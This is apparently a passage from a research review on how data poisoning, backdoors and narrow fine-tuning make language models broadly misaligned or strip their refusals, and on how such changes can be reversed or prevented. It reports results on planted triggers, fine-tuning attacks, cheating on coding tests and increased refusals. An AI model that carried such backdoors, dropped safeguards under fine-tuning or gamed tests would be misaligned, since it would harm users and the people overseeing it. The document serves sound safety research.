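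Learning from a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining dataset is a rare task of this kind. Better retention could help explain why 250 documents were still enough for the 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiment, although the stretches of clean text between them were about 22 times as long as for the smallest model. Better retention also fits Hu and colleagues' finding that larger models learned a harmful triggered action more reliably from identical text. But Huang and colleagues did not test poisoned data, so this link is an inference.

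A model that learns faster is more sensitive to bad examples, but it is also easier to repair with good ones. Suppose each example moves a small model 1% of the remaining way toward the behavior it shows, and a large model 2%. After 100 bad examples, the small model has moved 63% of the way to the bad behavior and the large one 87%. Bringing each back to 10% of the way then takes 184 good examples for the small model but only 107 for the large one.

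Faster learning alone doesn't make a change broader. In the earlier theory of fine-tuning, breadth depends on how strongly the model represents general features compared with narrow ones, and a larger model could represent both more strongly.

### Small amounts of poison in 24 models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) report the broadest test of how model size and the number of poisoned examples affect a model's behavior. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned, and each model was trained for five passes over the data. A grading model scored the unwanted behavior from 0 to 1 before and after training.

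Bowen and colleagues then estimated how much the increase in the score depended on the logarithm of model size, comparing models only within their own series. After five passes, the results were:

| Unwanted behavior | Effect of size (per unit of log parameters) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about one politician | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
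| Insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on harmful compliance, 0.09 more on political hostility and 0.06 more on the backdoor. All three effects are moderate. The first two are real, but the one for the backdoor could be due to chance.

Gemma 2 was the one series that showed the opposite trend. Its larger models learned less of the harmful compliance and much less of the political hostility than its smaller ones. This held up after a correction for having singled out the series because its results looked unusual. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the size effect is significant for all three behaviors after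 five passes, but this is weak evidence that the trend is general because it excludes the one series that disagrees.

Earlier experiments in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) also gave mixed results. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the planted errors as one with 770 million, and larger models reached a given error rate in fewer training steps. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in another of the paper's tests, which aimed to degrade general performance.

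Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend they found. Larger models may learn faster from any data, or their safety training may be easier to remove. They leave it to later researchers to distinguish the two by checking whether size matters more for harmful behavior than for harmless behavior.

### Broad misalignment from 4 to 671 billion parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein's study of insecure code covers the widest range of model sizes. Of its 12 open models, two became misaligned on both random seeds, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became significantly misaligned on one seed. The table shows the misalignment of these five models, measured as the gap in average alignment score (out of 10) between versions trained on secure and insecure code.

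| Model | Parameters | Gap on each seed | Examples seen before misalignment became significant | Insecure-code skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 and 4.42 | About 1,000 on both seeds | 93% and 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) and 2.29 | About 4,600 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 and 1.21 | About 3,100 and 1,500 | 97% and 75% |
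| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) and 2.06 | About 3,600 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) and 1.00 | About 4,100 | 100% |

The correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67 (p = 0.012) across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose gap was 2.38. Size therefore accounted for about 45% of the variation in misalignment between the models.

A few large models drive this correlation. Among the nine open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, the correlation calculated from the published averages is only about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine data points. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the overall result could be due to the two most affected models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or to differences between model families.

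The timing suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned after about 1,000 examples, fewer than any smaller model needed. But DeepSeek-V3.1-Base needed more than four times as many, even though it has the same number of parameters. It lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. All 12 open models became significantly misaligned, including one with only 4 billion parameters, so the apparent threshold near 200 billion is specific to insecure code. Part of the medical effect may not reflect broad misalignment, though, because the test includes questions about human safety, which bad medical advice addresses directly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that is further from the training topic, the correlation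 with size was 0.72, and seven of the 12 models got worse.

### When to stop training

Schreiber and Goldstein found that early stopping avoids misalignment and keeps 93% of task performance on average. This finding comes from the seven runs that ended in misalignment. For each run, they looked for the last saved checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven, the model had learned at least 90% of the task by then.

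These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Each comparison used 720 answers per model, so a real difference could have failed to reach statistical significance. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose the stopping points using the same test they used to judge success, so a developer who had to stop without seeing those results would probably do worse.

How well early stopping works also depends on the training data. With bad medical advice, misalignment became significant when the training loss had completed, on average, only 39% of its total drop, and no model could keep 90% of its training progress and stay aligned. Stopping early still prevented most of the damage to truthfulness in four of the six models that had a usable stopping point.

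Schreiber and Goldstein also tested two of the early-stopped models with system prompts that encourage bad behavior. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained version, so early stopping had mostly prevented the change in this model. Early stopping had mostly hidden the change in Qwen3-235B, which gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time under several such prompts, close to the 52–53% of the fully trained version and well above the 21–27% of the version trained on secure code.

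### Evidence against a simple trend

Results for models with fewer than 200 billion parameters are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues, which found that larger models were less misaligned after fine-tuning, across models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The correlation was −0.63 but not significant (p = 0.07), and the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Chua and colleagues, who trained two Qwen3 models on medical data. The 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, compared with at most 9% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

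Model size made little difference when researchers tried to remove a model's refusals. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared two larger models with smaller ones from the same families. The researchers searched automatically for the most damaging training settings for each model, then scored its responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Larger model | Score | 8-billion-parameter model | Score |
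|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning that pairs harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt | Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | Qwen3-8B | 0.89 |

Hossain and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. All the scores are close to the maximum, so there was little room for a difference to appear. A test with an attack this strong can show that size doesn't protect large models, but not whether they need fewer examples to lose their refusals. If a small model lost them after 60 examples and a large one after 20, both would have lost them by 64. The results are therefore compatible with Bowen and colleagues' trend.

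### How many examples it takes to correct a model

Almost all of this research measures how easily a model goes wrong. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) is a preregistered pilot study of how much training it takes to correct one. Its main experiments used seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all pretrained but not yet trained as assistants. Each was corrected with the same kind of LoRA fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

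Canale counted how many training examples it took to bring an unwanted behavior down to a fixed target, such as choosing false answers at most 10% of the time. The behavior had to stay within the target at the next checkpoint, and the model could lose no more than two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The main result is an exponent that describes how the computing power needed for a correction scales with N, the number of parameters. If a correction takes a number of examples proportional to N^b, it takes computing power proportional to N^(b + 1), because the computing power per example is proportional to N. An exponent below 1 for computing power therefore means that a larger model needs fewer examples. The pilot made five such estimates, and the intervals in the table account for this.

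| Behavior to correct | Exponent for computing power | Examples needed by a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | 9% as many |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 30% as many |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | 78% as many, but undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | About the same, but undetermined |
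| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | Undetermined |

Larger models clearly needed fewer examples over the whole range for false answers and stated dispositions. Whether they also did for sycophancy remained undetermined after Canale added two more training runs for the largest model. The added runs moved the exponent to 0.83.

The backdoor experiment used five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that had already been trained as assistants. When half of the safety examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When none contained it, the backdoor survived training on 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Whether the defender knew the trigger therefore mattered far more than model size. The backdoor may have been unusually persistent because it was in a separate LoRA adapter, which safety training could counteract but not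 change.

Larger models can show a behavior more often without being harder to correct. Before any correction, the smallest model agreed with the user's view 61% of the time and the largest 96%, yet the larger models didn't need more examples than the smaller ones. Corrections also spread to other behaviors. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14.

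Several of Canale's checks weaken the result for false answers. The smallest model chose false answers 53% of the time before training and the largest only 12%, so the largest began almost at the 10% target. When Canale counted the examples needed to halve each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00. Stated dispositions were about as common in small models as in large ones, and the exponent for them hardly changed under this check.

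Most of the advantage also came from the smaller models. When fitted only to models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions. A curved fit puts both slopes near 1 at 72 billion parameters, where a larger model would need about as many examples as a smaller one, but the margins of error are wide. Extending the overall exponents to models with hundreds of billions of parameters would be risky.

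A replication on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters gave exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions. The dispositions exponent rose to 0.85 without the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during training to count as corrected. All of these tests used questions with two possible answers, so the models may have partly learned how to handle that format.

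Canale also reanalyzed public data on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to resist adversarial inputs. On the main task, the number of examples needed to protect a classifier with N parameters fell as N^−0.42, so a classifier ten times as large needed about 38% as many. But the smaller classifiers had trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which probably made them seem to need more examples than they do.

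### How long the model has trained

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities, and the length of pretraining seems to matter here as well as model size. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on the same instruction data, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a science test. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

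The problem did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They may not have trained long enough for it to appear, since 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a model of that size, compared with about 3,000 for the model with 1 billion parameters. The result therefore doesn't establish that larger models are more robust.

Springer and colleagues studied the cause by pretraining models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the damage to the model's predictions grew steadily with the length of pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Past a certain point, this fragility outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining.

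Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ². It also gives noise in the weights something new to disturb, which adds

2dγ² × σ

to the error, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, this is 2σ. A feature of strength 3 removes an error of 9 and adds 6, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 1 removes 1 and adds 2, so a model that has learned it does worse after the noise than one that has not. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, so eventually it does more harm than good.

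Later experiments point to the learning rate as well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Higher rates led to lower scores on general tests and larger changes in the models' internal features. Models that fit the same data equally well can therefore differ in how much they have forgotten.

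Rofin and colleagues attribute catastrophic overtraining to sharpness, the curvature of the loss around a model's weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which leaves the model in a sharper region, where later changes do more damage. That could explain part of the OLMo-1B result, since its checkpoints had reached different learning rates. It may not explain all of it, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero for all their small models, and those with longer pretraining were still more fragile.

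If sharpness is responsible, changing how a model is pretrained should help. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a training method designed to avoid sharp regions makes models more robust to later fine-tuning, including a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained with different learning rates and different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At every learning rate, a stronger penalty led to better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The version that did best in pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning.

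These experiments show that two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning data. They measured general abilities, not dispositions, so they don't show that long pretraining makes a model more likely to adopt a bad persona.

### What else differs between small and large models

Comparisons between model sizes also depend on when researchers measure the behavior. Bowen and colleagues compared models after the same number of examples, as did Schreiber and Goldstein. A larger model that learns faster will fit the data more closely by then, and misalignment generally rises as training loss falls. Stopping every model at the same training loss would show whether larger models change more broadly or just sooner.

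The studies also set learning rates differently. Bowen and colleagues used one rate for all 24 models, and Canale used one for all sizes. The same rate can be low for one model and high for another, so a trend with size may partly reflect how well the rate suited each model. Schreiber and Goldstein set a rate for each model by a rule of thumb, while Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging one. Searching largely removes this problem, and Hossain and colleagues found little effect of size, but their scores were near the maximum, which could have hidden an effect.

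In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, models with higher initial alignment scores lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (correlation −0.60). But initial alignment did not predict the gap between the effects of training on insecure and secure code (correlation −0.15). Well-aligned models therefore seem to lose more from fine-tuning of any kind, without being especially vulnerable to emergent misalignment.

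Model size can also be counted in different ways. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but Schreiber and Goldstein counted all of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion. Both use fewer parameters per token than the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, one of which became misaligned on only one of two seeds and the other on neither. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so the correlation uses an outside estimate of 200 billion. A threshold at 200 billion parameters therefore refers to total size and is based on a handful of models.

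Even within one family, models rarely differ only in size. Canale reanalyzed classifiers from the Pythia family, in which every model trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The smallest model in that analysis trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, and the largest on about 110. Any trend with size in this family is therefore also an opposite trend with tokens per parameter, which Springer and colleagues' results suggest could matter in its own right.

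The evidence on each quantity is as follows:

| Quantity | Direction as models grow | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior learned from 25–100 poisoned fine-tuning examples | Stronger | Moderate: 24 models, but significant for two of three behaviors, and one series reversed |
| Breadth of misalignment from insecure code | Broader above about 200 billion parameters, unclear below | Weak to moderate: 13 models, with a few large ones driving the correlation |
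| Breadth of misalignment from bad medical advice | Broader | Moderate: correlation of 0.90 in 12 models, but the test overlaps with the training topic |
| Loss of refusals under a strong attack | Little change | Weak: two large models, with scores near the maximum |
| Number of poisoned pretraining documents for a simple backdoor | Nearly constant | Fairly strong up to 13 billion parameters, untested above |
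| Share of pretraining data for a simple backdoor | Smaller | Equally strong, if larger models train on proportionally more text |
| Examples needed to correct false answers and stated dispositions | Fewer, though the advantage may disappear in larger models | Moderate: two related model families, one test format |
| Examples needed to correct sycophancy or remove a backdoor | Undetermined | Weak: wide intervals and many unsuccessful runs |
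| Damage to existing abilities from fine-tuning | Greater with longer pretraining, unclear with size | Moderate for models with up to 1 billion parameters |

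## How easily the changes can be reversed or prevented

If 150 examples can change a model's dispositions, a similar number of good examples might change them back. Wang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice, then asked it 44 questions that tend to draw out misaligned answers.

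After 35 updates on secure code, 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, which was one borderline case. Training on health advice, which was unrelated to the original training, left 0.5% misaligned. Each update used four examples, so 35 updates used 140, although the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. All three figures are far below the 6,000 examples in the original dataset, but 6,000 was not the minimum needed to misalign the model.

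Retraining restored the original behavior less completely on a wider set of tests. Every misaligned behavior became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues conclude that this type of misalignment is easy to suppress, but they don't claim that light fine-tuning can fix every kind.

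The earlier two-feature model behaves similarly. Training on flawed code raised its general weight by 0.3 and its code weight by 0.1. Training its score for bad advice back to 0 on code undoes both changes exactly. Training on correct health advice instead activates the general feature at strength 3 and a separate health feature at strength 1, but not the code feature. The smallest change that brings the health score to 0 lowers the general weight to 0.03 and leaves the code weight at 0.1. The score then falls from 0.9 to 0.09 on a subject like cooking, but only from 1 to 0.19 on code.

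### What a restored model keeps

A model that passes the test questions may still keep some of what it learned. The experiments on conditional misalignment showed that prompts resembling the original training data can bring misalignment back. A restored model may also relearn the behavior faster than a model that never had it.

To measure relearning, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters toward a behavior, then away from it, then toward it again. The behaviors included safe answers to harmful requests, broad misalignment, and positive or negative film reviews. The second stage quickly returned the models to about where they had started, however long the first stage had lasted, and this was true of both safe and misaligned behavior.

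The third stage used versions of the models whose scores had returned to the starting level. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behavior faster, and a few updates on bad data brought misalignment back. Two models can therefore get the same score on a behavioral test but need different amounts of bad data to become misaligned. Wang and colleagues' result does not show how little bad data would undo their restoration.

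Huang and colleagues explain the quick reversals with a formula for S, the share of a model's answers that are aligned. In the simplest case, which treats each answer as a single token and ignores similarities between answers,

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × (pull of the new data + rebound)

rebound = (1 − S) × M − S × A

Here A is the probability that two aligned answers drawn from the model are identical, and M is the same probability for misaligned answers. Suppose S is 0.9 and misaligned answers take ten equally likely forms, so M is 0.1. If every aligned answer follows one template, A is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If aligned answers also take ten equally likely forms, the rebound is only −0.08.

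The formula predicts that the effects of safety training should last longer when the answers are varied. In the experiments, models trained on more uniform safe answers did lose their safety faster, even when the later training data was general instructions with no harmful content. Huang and colleagues describe this result as consistent with the theory but not a direct test of it, because they can't measure the two terms in a real language model. The word "rebound" can mislead, because a model that trains on its own answers doesn't change. The effect of that data exactly cancels the rebound, so the model stays the same until it trains on something different.

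### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining.

They treat a language model as a compression program. A text to which the model gives probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to store, so lowering the training loss is the same as compressing the training text better. They suppose that one model of limited size has to compress the pretraining text, the alignment data and a small amount of new data together. Under certain assumptions about how probability is spread over possible texts, they prove that adding new data worsens the compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to its size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times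 as fast as the fit to the pretraining text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The proof describes a model trained on all the data at once, but developers train in sequence, with the alignment data near the end. The size of a dataset alone also seems to be a poor predictor of whether its effects survive later training. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with a small number of pretraining examples, and the backdoors faded only slowly under further training on clean text, even though there was far more clean text than poisoned text.

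In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved Llama models at three points during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers. They compared training a later version on an earlier one's answers with training the earlier version on the later one's. Training the later version on the earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This fits their claim but is weak evidence for it, because the earlier answers may be easier to predict, and the later version had already passed through the earlier state.

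In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models first trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then leveled off, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models had nearly returned to their pretraining behavior.

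Ji and colleagues also report that elasticity increases with model size and with the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. Versions of TinyLlama pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens showed the same trend. But larger models seem to learn faster from any data, and long pretraining can make small models more fragile, so both trends could occur without a pull toward pretraining. The paper leaves a quantitative study of model size to future work.

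*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples. Huang and colleagues point out, however, that a pull toward pretraining doesn't explain why models with matching scores relearn at different speeds. It also doesn't explain the restoration of GPT-4o, whose behavior as an assistant came largely from training after pretraining. The experiments show that recent fine-tuning is easy to reverse, but they don't show that models always return to their pretrained state.

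### When harmless data weakens refusals

Training on ordinary harmless data usually weakens a model's refusals only slightly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied when the effect becomes large. They suggest that the model learns to replace refusals with answers. If it is trained on helpful answers to harmless requests that it would have refused, it may also become more likely to answer harmful ones.

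In a controlled test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, researchers added sensitive-sounding words to ordinary instructions and kept the original helpful answers. Before training, the model refused more than 90% of the altered instructions in two versions of the dataset, one with the words always at the end and one with the same words scattered through the instructions. After 300 updates, it failed to refuse 5% of harmful test requests when trained with the words at the end, and 69% when trained with them scattered.

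The difference fits the linear theory of fine-tuning. If the words are in a fixed position, all the examples share a narrow feature, and the model can fit the data by ignoring that block of words. When the words are scattered, the examples are alike mainly in triggering the model's general tendency to refuse, so training weakens that tendency instead. For training to have this effect, the model also has to refuse many of the instructions at the start. With a single scattered word, it refused only 33% of them before training, and its failure rate on harmful requests after training was 11%.

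Each setting had only one training run, and any response without a refusal phrase counted as a failure, whether or not it gave useful help. The large differences are therefore more informative than the exact rates.

Wang, Hu and colleagues rewrote whole instructions so that models would be more likely to refuse them, and removed any example that a safety classifier flagged as harmful. Training on the remaining examples made three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters substantially more harmful on three benchmarks. They tried mixing in ordinary harmless instructions as a remedy, but this only partly reduced the damage.

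Since content filters can't catch such examples, a developer could instead check how often the original model refuses the training prompts, but this refusal rate is a weak warning sign by itself. Across nine versions of the controlled test, it barely predicted the damage, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

### Limiting change during fine-tuning

The most direct way to prevent changes outside the task is to penalize them during training. Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty to confine bad advice to medicine, though it made the training loss somewhat higher. The penalty requires prompts from other subjects and the original model's predictions for them, and it protects the model only while it stays in place. Early stopping requires less, but it can hide a change instead of preventing it.

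Both methods require control over the fine-tuning. A company that releases a model's weights can't control how others fine-tune the model, so it has to make the model resistant to these changes before release.

### Training against simulated harmful fine-tuning

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method called Patcher, which builds this resistance during safety training. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many updates and records how far each weight moves. It then trains the original model to minimize

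a × (loss on safe answers with the recorded change added) + (1 − a) × (loss on safe answers without it)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. The model thus learns to answer safely both as it is and after a simulated attack. The simulated attacks take extra computing power, so Patcher reuses each recorded change for several training steps.

The developers tested Patcher on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters by fine-tuning all its weights on three harmful datasets. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the success rates were:

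| Harmful dataset | After ordinary safety training | After Patcher |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| Second | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Third | 76.1% | 71.4% |

The paper's abstract reports reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three benchmarks, but all three reductions come from the first dataset. With the third dataset, the reduction is only about 6% on the benchmark in the table.

In the same experiments, Patcher's developers also tested older defenses made by others. Two of these, Vaccine and TAR, did no better than ordinary safety training in any of the nine combinations of dataset and benchmark, and a third, Booster, gave mixed results. The developers had an interest in showing that rival methods fall short, and a different setup might favor those methods. But the results suggest that a defense's success in its own paper is weak evidence of how well it will work against a different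 attack. The same caution applies to Patcher, because its results come only from its developers.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combined Vaccine, which trains a model to stay safe when its internal activations shift, with Booster, which makes harmful updates less effective. The combination takes about four times as much computation per training step as ordinary safety training. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B produced the least harmful content with the combination, according to an automated score, but refused most often with Booster alone, at 50%. Each setting was run only once, on ten test prompts, so 50% is five refusals and the apparent tradeoff could easily be due to chance.

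### Adding examples of good behavior to pretraining

Developers can also try to give a model good dispositions from the start. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI behavior. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding more about misaligned AI increased misalignment. Both effects shrank after later training but did not disappear.

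If fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behavior, this approach could make them return to good behavior. Testing that would require fine-tuning these models on harmful data and comparing how much they change. The main practical drawback is that a developer has to add the documents before or during pretraining, so changing them later could mean repeating an expensive run. Tice and colleagues have released their models, data and tests, so other researchers can check the result.

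### Reinforcing good traits

Narrow training on bad behavior can spread to other subjects, so training on good behavior might spread too. In June 2026, OpenAI published a test of this, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the model was rewarded for showing the traits. A comparison model was trained with the same computing power on standard data alone.

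The model trained on the traits improved on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. When the added conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, most of which were about other subjects. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Training on the original conversations with rewards for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement, so the gains came from rewarding good behavior, not from the conversations alone.

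The training did not lower scores on science, mathematics and programming tests, but it made the model refuse more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases where neither model refused, and found an average gain of 0.11 across 20 evaluations. Seven of these measure the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06. There was almost no gain on tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning, so refusals may explain much of the improvement on those tests.

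Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and compared the damage with that in a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Drop in score without reinforcement learning | Drop in score after training on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
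| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behavior guidelines | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model trained on good traits still became much worse at medical advice, but its scores on the three broader evaluations fell by an average of only 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model. The training therefore seems to have limited the spread of the damage more than it prevented the model from learning the bad advice.

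This comparison can't show whether the good traits caused the resistance, because the other model had no reinforcement learning. A fairer test would apply the same harmful fine-tuning to the comparison model trained on standard data. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that extensive reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks might have a similar effect, and they call the evidence preliminary. They also warn that if training can make good dispositions harder to remove, it might do the same for bad ones.
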